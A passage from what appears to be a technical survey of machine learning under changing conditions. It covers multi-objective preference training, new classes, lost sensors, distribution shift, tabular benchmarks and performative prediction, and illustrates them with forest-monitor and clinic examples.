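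A single model can also take the objective weights as part of its input. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) does this with MAESTRO, which begins each request with an instruction such as to be 80 percent harmless and 20 percent helpful. During training, the reward for an answer is the weighted sum of its scores. Suppose a cautious answer scores 0.9 for harmlessness and 0.2 for helpfulness, and a frank one scores 0.5 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the cautious answer gets a reward of 0.76 and the frank one gets 0.58. Reversing the weights changes the rewards to 0.34 and 0.82, so the frank answer is now preferred. The model can learn from this to answer the same question differently for different weights.

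It is hard to decide which objective weights to use in training. Lee and colleagues found that training mainly on balanced weights was enough for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, it left the model with a much narrower range of trade-offs, which training near the extremes restored. MAESTRO therefore adjusts the mix of weights during training. It draws a batch of weights, generates answers and checks which weights go with low rewards. If answers do badly when humour has a high weight, the next batch contains more such weights. A low reward can also mean that a balance is hard for any model, so some of this extra training may achieve little.

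Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with merged and single-model methods on two collections of conversations and a summarisation task, using up to three objectives. MAESTRO had the best Pareto front on most tasks, with the largest advantages at weights that a fixed mix had neglected. Training took 8.95 GPU hours, less than half the time of the fastest competitor and a tenth of the time for separate models. Because MAESTRO optimises a weighted sum, its guarantee covers only the points on the front that a weighted sum can reach.

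He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, show another weakness of such sums with a simulated fisherman who can catch fish or gather wood. Nine models trained with different weights each favoured one activity almost entirely. This is what one would expect if time spent on either activity pays at a constant rate: above some weight only wood is worthwhile, and below it only fish. Their method, MOC, adds a penalty when the rewards $R$ differ from the requested weights $p$ by more than a tolerance $\phi$:

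$$\max_\theta\ c_1\,\langle p,J\rangle-c_2\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{MSE}(\mathbb{E}[R],p)-\phi\big),$$

where $J$ contains the usual training objectives and MSE is the mean squared difference. A single MOC model followed the requested balance and stayed on the front. The penalty has a drawback, since it also applies when the model exceeds the request. Rewards of 0.9 and 0.9 are better than a requested 0.5 and 0.5, yet they give a mean squared difference of 0.16.

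None of these methods handles an objective that was absent from training. MAESTRO and MOC have one weight for each reward used in training, and the "unseen preferences" on which He and colleagues report good results are new weightings of the same rewards. If brevity was not one of those rewards, a user who wants short answers has no weight to change. Writing "be 50 percent brief" in the prompt might work, because language models can interpret such requests, but the training does not guarantee it. Merging is somewhat more flexible, since a developer could train one extra model for brevity and add it to the average.

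Methods that use only instructions can accept any objective a user can describe. *MATO* (2026) compared several methods at six balances of helpfulness and humour. Trained methods moved smoothly from one extreme to the other, but were generally worse overall and more prone to exploiting flaws in the reward models without giving better answers. Existing methods that used only instructions gave better answers but responded unevenly to changes in the weights. *MATO*'s own method, which combines a separate set of word scores for each preference, improved both the answers and the evenness of the response. Research has therefore moved well beyond Zhou's description for known objectives with changing weights, but much less for objectives that nobody anticipated.

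### A new loss is not a new measure

The measure people use to judge a model and the loss that training minimises can change independently. In *Success Can Still Fail*, Ng and Dodgson (2026) changed only the loss. They trained a language model to delete unneeded files, and counted an attempt as a success if it removed at least 5 percent of the disposable files, left protected files intact and kept the system usable. In each round, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the model's successful attempts.

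The DFT loss gives less influence to words that the model considers unlikely. For a word with a probability of 10 percent, it cuts the usual push towards that word from 0.90 to 0.09. After six rounds, models trained with DFT succeeded on 22.2 percent of test items. Ng and Dodgson then trained new models on the same data with ASFT, which adds a penalty for moving away from the original model, and these succeeded on 66.8 percent. In another experiment, they switched from DFT to ASFT at round 3. By round 9, success was 85.5 percent, compared with 85.8 percent for models trained with ASFT throughout.

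These experiments kept the same definition of success, so they show that a better loss can improve results on an existing objective. They cover one model, one task and three starting datasets. The same study also shows that the ranking of two unchanged models can reverse when the objective changes from the success rate to the amount deleted. On data that ASFT models had collected, the model trained with ASFT succeeded on 61.5 percent of items and removed 18.2 percent of disposable files on average, while the model trained with a third loss succeeded on 38.5 percent and removed 26.3 percent.

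When a new measure does require a new loss, training need not start from scratch. Khan and Swaroop (2021), in *Knowledge-Adaptation Priors*, use the old model's predictions to stand in for much of the old training data. For logistic regression with predictions $h_i(w)$ and a penalty of $\frac{\delta}{2}\|w\|^2$, the old weights $w_*$ satisfy

$$\sum_i x_i\,[h_i(w_*)-y_i]+\delta w_*=0,$$

because the slope of the training loss is zero at its minimum. The slope of the data part at any other weights is therefore

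$$\sum_i x_i\,[h_i(w)-y_i]=\sum_i x_i\,[h_i(w)-h_i(w_*)]-\delta w_*.$$

The right-hand side no longer contains the labels $y_i$, so a developer can replace the penalty and retrain exactly, using only the old inputs and the old model. Using a small, well-chosen sample of the inputs gives an approximate result. On images of handwritten digits, neural networks adapted with 2 to 5 percent of the past data came close to full retraining.

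Changing how much each type of error counts is harder than changing the penalty. If a missed patient now counts nine times as much as a false alarm, each term in the sum needs a weight that depends on whether the patient was sick, so the labels no longer cancel. The clinic could still move the threshold without labels if the model's probabilities were calibrated, but retraining the model would require labels for at least some of the old cases.

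## Performance when several things change at once

Zhou treats the four kinds of change separately but notes that they often occur together in practice. In a forest, for example, a drought can reduce sap flow in the same summer that a new pest arrives and several sensor batteries run out. By his standard, a learner in such conditions should have very low error on usual cases and never more than bearable error on rare ones.

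### Separate limits for usual and rare cases

Let $E_1(h)$ be the error rate of model $h$ on usual cases and $E_2(h)$ its error rate on rare ones. The requirement is

$$P\big(E_i(h)\le\epsilon_i\big)\ge1-\delta_i\quad\text{for }i=1,2,\qquad \epsilon_1\le\epsilon_2\le\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the highest error the user can bear. The total error is

$$E=E_1(h)+\gamma E_2(h),$$

and $\gamma$ sets how much the rare cases count. With error rates of 2 and 10 percent and $\gamma=0.5$, the total is $0.02+0.5\times0.10=0.07$. If each limit holds with a probability of 95 percent, the chance that at least one fails is at most 10 percent, so both hold with a probability of at least 90 percent.

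Unlike an ordinary error rate, $E$ does not depend on how common the rare cases are. If they make up 1 percent of the data, the ordinary error rate in the example is 2.1 percent. Getting every rare case wrong would raise that rate only to 3.0 percent, but would raise $E$ from 0.07 to 0.52.

Neither figure accounts for how much damage each error does. Zhou argues that rare events in open environments can cause extremely large losses, and that heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, describe them better. Suppose most misdiagnoses lose the forest service one tree, but one in 10,000 lets a pest spread and destroys a million trees. The average loss is about 101 trees per misdiagnosis. A sample of 1,000 misdiagnoses has a 90 percent chance of containing no such disaster. Its average loss would be one tree without a disaster and about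 1,001 with one, so no sample of this size gives an average near the true one. A model trained to minimise average loss on such a sample would usually ignore the disasters, because the sample would usually contain none.

More data would eventually solve the problem in this example, because the cost has an upper limit. Some distributions have no such limit. In a Pareto distribution, the probability that a cost exceeds $x$ is $x^{-a}$ for $x\ge1$. With $a=1.5$, the sample average still approaches the true mean of 3, but the variance is infinite and ordinary confidence intervals are wrong. With $a=1$ or less, there is no finite mean to estimate. The central limit theorem, which justifies those intervals, does hold for a Pareto distribution with $a=3$, so Zhou's statement that it does not hold for heavy-tailed distributions is too broad. The problem arises only when errors have costs, and cannot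 affect $E_1$ and $E_2$ themselves, because they always lie between 0 and 1.

A more practical objection is that the service must identify and sample the rare cases before it can measure $E_2$. To show with 95 percent confidence that the error on rare trees is below 10 percent, it needs at least 29 of them, all diagnosed correctly, because $0.9^{29}\approx0.047$. If one tree in 100 is rare, rangers would need to examine about 2,900 trees to find that many. No number of trees would be enough for a pest that has never reached the region. The impossibility results for new classes and concept drift also rule out a guarantee that covers every possible change. The requirement is still useful for rare conditions that people can foresee, such as a drought or the loss of five sensors, because the service can test the monitor under each of them.

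### When one change defeats the remedy for another

Drift in a known class can look like a new class. Suppose 80 percent of the training trees are healthy and 20 percent have rust, and the two groups have clearly different readings. A year later, half the trees have rust, and no new disease has appeared. The basic version of EULAC, which subtracts the training distribution from the unlabelled data, estimates the share $\theta$ of known-class trees as the largest value that fits the data. Only half the trees are now healthy, so $0.8\,\theta$ cannot exceed 0.5, and $\theta$ is 0.625. The method then treats the remaining 37.5 percent of the trees as having a new disease, although they all have ordinary rust.

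A new class can also make a correction for drift inaccurate. The medical test used earlier to illustrate label shift flags 80 percent of patients with the known illness and 10 percent of healthy ones. Suppose 10 percent of a population have the known illness, 70 percent are healthy, and 20 percent have a new illness that the test flags half the time. The test then flags 25 percent of the population, and the label shift formula gives $(0.25-0.10)/0.70=21$ percent for the known illness, about twice the true share.

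Missing features can also hide new classes. If a new disease shows only in sap flow and that sensor fails, filling in the missing values with the average makes every infected tree look normal, so a new-class detector can't find the disease.

### New classes with changing class frequencies

EULAC-shift, which Zhang and colleagues presented together with the basic method, allows the known classes to become more or less common. It gives each of the $K$ known classes its own share $\theta_k$:

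$$P_{\text{test}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_kP_k+\Big(1-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k\Big)P_{\text{new}}.$$

The corresponding risk is

$$R(f)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k\,\mathbb{E}_{P_k}[f_{\text{new}}(x)-f_k(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\Big[\psi(f_{\text{new}}(x))+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\psi(-f_k(x))\Big].$$

Only the first part differs from the basic version. The method estimates each $\theta_k$ by comparing the labelled instances of class $k$ with all the unlabelled data. In the rust example, the estimated shares are 0.5 for healthy trees and 0.5 for rusty ones, so the share left for a new disease is 0.

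This works so well because the two groups do not overlap. If 90 percent of healthy trees and 10 percent of rusty ones had high sap flow, and the rest had low sap flow, half the readings in a forest with equal numbers of each would be high. The largest share of healthy trees consistent with those readings is $0.5/0.9=56$ percent, and the largest share of rusty trees is the same, so the two estimates add up to 111 percent. Each known class therefore needs some readings that no other class produces.

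Zhang and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with the digits 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 as known classes. These were equally common in the labelled data, and the other five digits made up half of the unlabelled data. At the strongest shift, the known digits' shares of the known instances ranged from 6 to 34 percent. LACU-SVM and basic EULAC, which ignore such changes, became markedly less accurate as the shift grew. EULAC-shift was the most accurate under strong shift and about as accurate as its competitors when there was no shift. The experiment changed only the class frequencies, so the data satisfied the method's assumption exactly. In a drought, rusty trees would also give different readings than before, which would violate that assumption.

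### New classes when known ones change in other ways

In *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025) allow almost any change in the known classes, which they call background shift. They drop the assumption that each class keeps the same appearance and make two others. At least one candidate model must perfectly separate instances of new classes from instances of known ones, and every kind of known-class instance in the new data must be one that could have appeared in training.

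They also show that a weaker condition, which can be enough under label shift, is not enough once the known classes can change in other ways. The condition is that each known class has some readings of its own, free of new instances. When the known classes can change in these other ways, every algorithm has an expected error of at least 50 percent in some environment that meets the condition, even though a perfect classifier exists there.

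Their method, CoLOR, looks for a detector that flags at least a share $a$ of the unlabelled instances while flagging as few training instances as possible:

$$\min_h\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[h\text{ flags }x_i]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}[h\text{ flags }x'_j]\ge a,$$

with $n$ training instances $x_i$ and $m$ unlabelled ones $x'_j$. Nobody knows the right $a$, so one network trains detectors for several values at once. CoLOR keeps the detector that flags the most unlabelled instances while flagging less than 1 percent of held-out training instances.

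An alternative to CoLOR is a domain discriminator, a classifier that learns to distinguish the unlabelled data from the training data. Suppose 100 of 1,000 training trees had low sap flow. After a drought, 600 of 1,000 unlabelled trees have low sap flow, 350 are normal, and 50 have a new disease with readings absent from training. A tree with low sap flow then has an 86 percent chance ($600/700$) of belonging to the unlabelled set. With a threshold of 50 percent, the discriminator therefore flags 650 unlabelled trees, of which only 50 have the new disease. CoLOR cannot flag the trees with low sap flow, because that would also flag 10 percent of the training trees.

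The discriminator would still rank the 50 infected trees highest if it had unlimited data, but with limited data it may mainly detect the drought, which affects far more trees. Chaudhari and colleagues proved that in a simplified setting with a rare new class and a large background shift, the discriminator's AUROC falls below 50 with high probability while CoLOR's exceeds 90.

In the main experiment, the known classes were types of indoor scene, such as shops and workplaces, and the new class was an outdoor scene that made up about 7 percent of the new photographs. The mix of subtypes within the known classes also changed, which created the background shift. The table also gives AUPRC, a measure that falls sharply when most of the flagged photographs don't belong to the new class. Random guessing would score about 7 out of 100 on this measure.

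| Method | AUROC, no shift | AUROC, shift | AUPRC, no shift | AUPRC, shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain discriminator | 100 | 91 | 100 | 54 |
| uPU | 100 | 76 | 100 | 21 |
| PULSE | 82 | 73 | 20 | 15 |
| ANNA | 95 | 93 | 90 | 73 |
| CoLOR | 100 | 98 | 99 | 91 |

PULSE handles new classes under label shift, uPU subtracts the known data much as EULAC does, and ANNA works only on images. A test without background shift can be misleading. The methods in the first two rows had perfect scores on that test but did much worse than CoLOR once the known classes changed.

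CoLOR's advantage was smaller elsewhere. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, its AUROC was 77, against 76 for the next-best method, and it scored lower than PULSE, 59 against 62, on a measure that also counts accuracy on known classes. Better features also reduced the harm. A classifier without any adaptation correctly identified 72 percent of the known indoor scenes with a ResNet-50 backbone and 97 percent with a CLIP backbone, although CLIP's training data may have included the same kinds of scene.

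The second assumption is the most likely to fail in a forest. A monitor's training data would include no readings from dormant trees if it were collected only in summer, so CoLOR could flag every healthy tree in winter as new. Training data from a whole year would largely remove this problem.

### New sensors under new conditions

FESL learns a map from new sensors' readings to old sensors' readings while both are working. This map can fail when conditions change. Suppose a new sensor's voltage is $T^2/100$ at a temperature of $T$ degrees, and temperatures stay between 5 and 15 degrees while both sensors are working. The straight line $T\approx10+5(V-1)$ is wrong by at most 1.25 degrees in this range, but at 30 degrees the voltage is 9 and the line gives 50 degrees. Even a perfect map would only reconstruct the old model's inputs, and that model's diagnoses may no longer be right.

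Zhang and colleagues, in *Learning with Feature and Distribution Evolvable Streams*, avoid the map. They divide the data into three stages: labelled data with the old features, a short overlap with both sets of features, and unlabelled data with only the new ones. The distribution may change between stages but not within them. Let $g$ be a classifier on the old features and $h$ one on the new features. Their bound has the form

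$$R_{\text{now}}(h)\le\hat R_{\text{old}}(g)+D_{\text{old}\to\text{overlap}}+D_{g,h}+D_{\text{overlap}\to\text{now}}+\text{a term for limited data}.$$

The first $D$ measures the change from the old stage to the overlap, using the old features. The last measures the change from the overlap to the present, using the new features. $D_{g,h}$ is the disagreement between $g$ and $h$ on the overlap instances. Each instance has one true label, whichever sensors describe it, so the two classifiers should agree, and measuring their disagreement doesn't require labels. Zhang and colleagues call the worst-case sum of the three terms the evolving discrepancy. If the old error is 5 percent and the three terms are 4, 3 and 6 percentage points, the bound is 18 percent plus the term for limited data.

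Their algorithm trains neural networks to make this sum small, and gives less weight to instances that fit the later stages poorly. But computing the exact discrepancy requires labels for the overlap and the present, which are missing. Zhang and colleagues replace them with the classifiers' predictions, so the bound needs extra terms for how far those classifiers are from the truth. These terms cannot be estimated from unlabelled data, so concept drift can still cause a large error while the measured discrepancy stays small.

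### Changes in real streams

The methods so far handle chosen pairs of changes, while OEBench uses streams in which changes occurred naturally. Diao and colleagues collected tabular streams with more than 5,000 rows and at least five features, and excluded those without a meaningful order in time, such as a set of poker hands. They split the remaining 55 streams into windows and applied five detectors for changes in the inputs, four for changes in the relation between inputs and labels, and two for outliers.

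The detectors found frequent drift and outliers in most of these streams. Diao and colleagues checked the detectors on artificial streams. With 400, 800 and 1,600 outliers among 50,000 instances, the outlier measure gave 0.9, 1.6 and 3.2 percent, which is almost exactly right, but these outliers were extreme. The measure for input drift was much less precise. When the number of blocks with different distributions rose from 4 to 16, and the number of changes between blocks from 3 to 15, it rose only from 0.289 to 0.356. It can help rank streams by drift, but it is a poor measure of how often drift occurs.

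The benchmark then compares ten algorithms on five streams, chosen by clustering to represent the rest. The table gives results for four of the algorithms and the best result among all ten. The first three rows show error rates, and the last two show mean squared errors.

| Stream | Plain neural network | iCaRL | Boosted trees | SEA, boosted trees | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room occupancy | 0.214 | 0.136 | 0.181 | 0.151 | 0.136 (iCaRL) |
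| Electricity prices | 0.311 | 0.286 | 0.256 | 0.264 | 0.250 (adaptive random forest) |
| Insects | 0.269 | 0.306 | 0.306 | 0.291 | 0.269 (plain network, tied) |
| Air quality | 0.166 | 0.182 | 0.498 | 0.519 | 0.166 (plain network, tied) |
| Power use | 0.793 | 0.818 | 0.800 | 0.835 | 0.779 (distillation) |

iCaRL stores examples close to each class average, and SEA keeps several models and replaces the worse ones. No algorithm was best overall. Elastic weight consolidation and distillation, two remedies for forgetting, did about as well as the plain network on most streams while requiring roughly twice the computation. This is understandable, because they protect old knowledge, whereas the benchmark scores predictions for the next window. The adaptive random forest took 30 to 1,000 times as long as the other tree methods.

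Individual streams show how the changes interfere with each other. In a set of Beijing weather and pollution records, one entry gives the precipitation as 999,990, when the normal range is 0 to 100. After training on it, a neural network's loss became enormous or infinite, while a decision tree's loss tripled. Deleting extreme values would prevent this, but the outlier detectors also reacted to the real Beijing flood of July 2012, and a model cannot learn about floods if those records are deleted. Removing outliers before training lowered the loss on the air-quality stream but did not help on the room-occupancy stream.

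Training on more past data could also make a model worse. A decision tree trained on the first 11 windows of another air-quality stream had a loss of 0.347 on the twelfth. Training only on windows 7 to 11, which followed a drift, reduced the loss to 0.299.

OEBench does not include changes of objective. It also groups new classes with outliers, so it does not test whether a model can learn a new class. Only one of its five representative streams has missing values, which is too few to show whether drift and missing values together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

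### TabPFN v2 in four separate tests

*Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* covers all four kinds of change, but one at a time and partly on different datasets. TabPFN v2 takes a new table's labelled rows as input and predicts the remaining labels without further training. The paper compares it with three tree methods (random forest, XGBoost and CatBoost) and three neural networks (MLP, RealMLP and ModernNCA).

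To test how models handle new classes, the evaluators left out one class of a dataset at a time and checked whether the model's outputs distinguished it from the others. TabPFN v2's AUROC was 51.1 on eye movements, 52.2 on contraceptive choices, 53.3 on red wines and 66.7 on white wines, and only the last of these is clearly better than guessing. MLP scored higher on two of the four datasets, with 52.7 on contraceptive choices and 70.0 on red wines, so the results don't support the evaluators' conclusion that TabPFN v2 was consistently better than its rivals.

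The feature test uses the TabFSBench datasets. With 40 percent of the features removed, TabPFN v2's accuracy on two-class tasks fell from 85.2 to 72.5 percent. CatBoost fell from 86.9 to 76.4, MLP from 80.5 to 74.3, and XGBoost from 84.2 to 62.4. TabPFN v2 therefore lost more accuracy than CatBoost and MLP but much less than XGBoost. In regression, it had the lowest error of the seven models with 20 or 40 percent of the features removed.

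On nine datasets with distribution change, XGBoost was more accurate than TabPFN v2 under both concept drift and covariate shift, though its lead was smaller under covariate shift. In the test of objectives, which scored the same models by four measures, TabPFN v2 was competitive on accuracy and AUROC but clearly worse on F1 and balanced accuracy, which give more weight to rare classes. This does not test adaptation to a new objective. A lower threshold for the rare class might have recovered much of the loss.

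The evaluation ends with average ranks, where 1 is best. The published feature ranks do not match the published feature results. Random forest has the best feature rank, 1.78, but the lowest two-class accuracy of all seven models when 80 percent of the features are removed. The table adds feature ranks recalculated from the average results for the three types of task at six levels of feature removal, including no removal.

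| Model | New classes | Features, published | Features, recalculated | Distribution | Objectives | Average, published | Average, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 5.6 | 3.89 | 2.7 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.37 | 3.1 |
| XGBoost | 4.1 | 4.89 | 4.1 | 2.25 | 2.75 | 3.49 | 3.3 |
| TabPFN v2 | 1.8 | 4.06 | 4.1 | 4.25 | 4.00 | 3.53 | 3.5 |
| Random forest | 4.2 | 1.78 | 5.1 | 5.00 | 4.75 | 3.93 | 4.8 |

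The evaluators recommend tree methods for general use, and TabPFN v2 for small datasets, covariate shift and balanced classes. The recalculation supports CatBoost and XGBoost but not random forest. The average gives detection of new classes as much weight as the other tests, although nearly all the models were close to guessing on it. Without that test, TabPFN v2 would be further behind.

### What newer benchmarks test

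Newer versions of TabPFN have since appeared, and most newer tests concern distribution change. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine pretrained models, including TabPFN v2 to v3, on loan repayment, lead levels in children's blood and voter turnout. AUROC was between 0.3 and 6 points lower on the shifted data, depending on the type of shift, and models that did better on familiar data also tended to do better on shifted data. The study reports results on familiar and shifted data separately, which is close to what Zhou requires. But it included no tree methods, so it cannot show whether the newer models have overtaken CatBoost.

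*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests whether a system can recognise the shifts that reduce the accuracy of TabPFN v2.5 or a similar model, TabICL v2. Some shifts in its 14 datasets ruin accuracy and others do no harm, so an alarm for every change would be of little use. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) address the main weakness of OEBench's drift figures by inserting artificial drift into seven real datasets. They know exactly when the drift occurs, so they can score 14 detectors on how promptly each one reacts.

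*End-to-End Compression for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests TACO, a model that compresses the labelled rows before using them, on TabFSBench, a benchmark for feature change, and TableShift, a benchmark for distribution change. Compression did not make the model less robust on the two TableShift datasets that all the compared models could process.

| Study | New classes | Features | Distribution | Objective |
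|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diao and colleagues | only as outliers | missing values | yes | no |
| *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2* | detection only | yes | yes | four measures, no adaptation |
| *End-to-End Compression* | no | yes | yes | no |
| Loza and colleagues | no | no | yes | no |
| *When to Trust a PFN* | no | no | yes | no |
| Cerqueira and colleagues | no | no | yes | no |

Only OEBench includes several kinds of change in the same data, but nobody controls which ones occur. A controlled test could take one stream and switch each of the four changes on or off, which gives 15 combinations besides the unchanged stream. Testing just the six pairs would show, for example, whether a model that can handle a dead sensor or a drought separately can also handle both at once.

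## Whether the four kinds are distinct and complete

A test that switches the four kinds of change on and off assumes that they are separate. To check this, write the forest monitor's situation at time $t$ as

$$(\mathcal{Y}_t,\ F_t,\ P_t,\ M_t),$$

where $\mathcal{Y}_t$ is the set of diagnoses it can give, $F_t$ the set of working sensors, $P_t$ the joint distribution of readings and diagnoses, and $M_t$ the measure of success. A supervised learning problem, as textbooks define it, has no other parts, so any change to the problem alters at least one of the four. In this narrow sense the classification is complete. But some changes can be rewritten as others, and two changes to the same part may need different remedies.

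### A new class as label shift

If $\mathcal{Y}$ lists every disease that could ever occur, a new disease doesn't change the list, but its frequency rises from zero. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) study this version of the problem in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, where known classes may become more or less common but still look the same.

The usual correction for label shift fails for a new class because the training data contain no examples of it to reweight. If a disease rises from 0 to 10 percent of trees, its weight would be $0.1/0$, and its column in the confusion matrix contains only zeros.

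Unlabelled data can help, but only under further conditions. The new class must be absent from some part of the feature space where the known classes differ enough to reveal their shares. Garg and colleagues proved that this condition is necessary but not sufficient, as an invented example with four levels of sap flow shows:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy trees | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
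| Rusty trees | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0% |
| Unlabelled trees | 26% | 18% | 26% | 30% |

If 40 percent of the unlabelled trees are healthy and 20 percent rusty, the new disease is absent from levels 1 and 2. If the shares are 20 and 40 percent, it is absent from levels 2 and 3. Both answers fit the data exactly and meet the condition. One solution is to assume that each known class has some readings of its own, as EULAC-shift does. Another is to assume that the new class never overlaps with the known ones. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) objects that many common distributions violate such assumptions. For example, the density of a normal distribution is never zero.

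Small errors in the estimated shares of the known classes can also hide the new class. If ten known classes each make up 9 percent of the trees and each estimate is one point too high, the estimates add up to 100 percent and leave no room for a new disease that affects 10 percent. Garg and colleagues' method, PULSE, therefore first estimates the relative frequencies of the known classes, reweights the training data to match, and then estimates a single share for the new class.

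Label shift also shows why a learner can't simply ignore a class that disappears, as Zhou claims it can. Suppose a tree's readings used to indicate a 60 percent chance of rust and a 40 percent chance of root rot, and then rust dies out. An unchanged monitor still answers "rust", which is now always wrong. Giving rust a weight of zero changes the diagnosis to root rot.

### Lost and new features

A lost feature can be treated as missing data. Let $\xi_j$ be 1 if sensor $j$ works and 0 if not, and suppose the monitor receives zero from a dead sensor. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Helen Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) proved that if the monitor also receives $\xi$, a change in how often sensors fail is a covariate shift. This holds when failures are independent of the readings, or depend only on the readings of sensors that never fail.

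In the extreme case, the sensor works throughout training and then fails permanently. The old and new inputs then do not overlap, so importance weighting fails, as it did for a new class. But the engineers can create examples without the lost feature by deleting the sensor's readings from the old data, and then retrain. They have no similar way to create readings from an unknown disease.

The reduction to covariate shift fails if nobody records which values are missing. At one healthcare provider, Helen Zhou and colleagues found a vaccination entry for only 40.5 percent of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19, although the region's true vaccination rate was between 75.7 and 90.3 percent according to public data. Adding a question to the intake form would raise the recorded share without any change in the patients. If entries go missing at random, comparing the recorded shares is enough to reproduce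 the new conditions in the old data. For example, if the share falls from 80 to 40 percent, this can be done by deleting half of the old entries at random.

A new sensor measures something that always existed but nobody observed. Formally, this is the same missing-data problem in reverse, but the old data contain no values for the new feature, so its relationship to disease can be learned only from new data.

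New features can reveal new classes. In *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns*, Zhang, Zhao and Zhou (2020) describe health centres that record lung cancer as asthma or pneumonia because they have no CT scanners. Their method sets aside patients whom the classifier diagnoses with low confidence, tries candidate tests on a limited budget, and keeps the test that most improves the classifier. It assumes that high-confidence diagnoses are correct, so it misses cancers that look exactly like typical pneumonia.

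### When a new objective acts like a new distribution

A changed objective does not change the data, but it can affect the best model in the same way as label shift. If a missed patient starts to count nine times as much as a false alarm, the clinic's threshold for flagging patients falls from 50 to 10 percent. If both errors still count equally but the odds of being sick rise ninefold, a patient with an old score of 10 percent now has a 50 percent chance of being sick, so the clinic should flag the same patients as in the first case.

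The equivalence holds only for objectives that assign a weight to each type of error. A change in class frequencies cannot represent a goal such as saving power. The clinic can also detect a shift in frequencies from new data, but it has to learn from people that their objectives have changed.

### Are there really four?

The best argument for keeping the four kinds is that each calls for different information, even where the mathematics overlaps:

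| Change | Can be written as | What the learner still needs |
|---|---|---|
| New class | label shift from zero | instances of the new class |
| Lost feature | covariate shift, if missing values are marked | old data with the feature deleted |
| New feature | a variable missing from all old data | new data that include it |
| New error costs | label shift | a statement or choice by the users |

By the same argument, however, there should be more than four kinds. Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift all change $P_t$, but they need different corrections, and the wrong one can do harm. Chaudhari and colleagues' result on background shift is one example of how much the type of shift matters. The four kinds are therefore convenient headings, but they don't determine the remedy. A forest service that knew only that the distribution had changed could not choose a method.

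The division also encourages methods built for only one kind of change. For example, Zhu and colleagues note that detectors for new classes may reject familiar objects under unfamiliar conditions.

### Other ways to classify change

Research on dataset shift defines shift as a change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. This definition can cover new classes and missing features, as described above, but not a change in what users want.

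The open-world cycle of rejecting, grouping and learning unknown instances classifies the learner's tasks rather than the changes it faces, and covers only changes to the label set. Zhu and colleagues criticize most studies for treating one step in isolation, because learning a class changes which instances the model should reject next. Wang (2025), in *Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning Foundations, Frameworks, and Future Directions*, also finds that the field lacks a unified theory, and reviews a proposed one. It holds that the model's internal representation of an input should preserve what distinguishes the known classes, discard other detail, and reveal as little as possible about unknown classes. This last aim conflicts with the grouping step, which requires the model to represent differences between unknown classes.

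Dietterich separates known unknowns from unknown unknowns by whether the designers included them in the system's model. A dead battery is a known unknown if the model assigns it a probability, and an unknown unknown if it does not. A change of any of the four kinds can be either, and the distinction shows which changes engineers can prepare for. The terms are not standard. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) uses "unknown unknowns" for confident wrong predictions. Dietterich also lists badly stated goals, such as telling a self-driving car to reach the airport as soon as possible. Such an objective is wrong from the start, so the system can fail even if nothing changes.

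Su (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Learning Objects*, says a robot should be able to revise its inputs, outputs, learning model, action routines and the relations among them. This list omits data distributions and measures of success, so it complements Zhou's classification more than it replaces it. In a small simulation with four objects, adding features raised recognition accuracy from 0.419 to 0.845. However, the experiment supplied the candidate features, including colour and weight, and choosing among supplied features is much easier than finding one nobody had thought of.

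### Predictions that change the data

None of these classifications singles out changes that the model itself causes. Performative prediction is the study of models whose predictions affect what they predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, write the data distribution as $D(\theta)$, which depends on the parameters $\theta$ of the deployed model. A model is stable if it is the best one for the data that it produces:

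$$\theta_{\text{stable}}\in\arg\min_\theta\ \mathrm{Risk}\big(\theta,D(\theta_{\text{stable}})\big).$$

Suppose the monitor forecasts that a share $\theta$ of the trees will be infected, and foresters spray more when the forecast is higher, so that the infected share is $0.6-0.5\,\theta$. A forecast of 0.6 then leads to an infected share of 0.3. If the monitor is retrained after each outcome, its next forecasts are 0.3, 0.45 and 0.375, and they converge to 0.4, the only forecast that equals the infected share it produces.

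Retraining does not always converge. If the infected share is $0.9-1.25\,\theta$, retraining from a forecast of 0.5 gives 0.275, then 0.556, then 0.205, with larger swings each time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a general condition for convergence, $\epsilon<\gamma/\beta$. Here $\epsilon$ is how strongly the data respond to the model, $\beta$ is how strongly the slope of the loss responds to the data, and $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss. With squared error, $\beta=\gamma$, so $\epsilon$ must be below 1. A drift detector would detect drift in both forests, but in the second, retraining causes the next drift.

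A stable forecast can still lead to a bad outcome. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that accurate prediction is always possible, no matter how predictions influence the data, but that such predictions are often undesirable. In the first forest, the accurate forecast leaves 40 percent of the trees infected, while a false forecast of 0.8 would reduce this to 20 percent. The foresters would do better to choose the amount of spraying directly than to let the forecast determine it.

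If $\phi$ is the current model, the risk of a new one splits into two parts:

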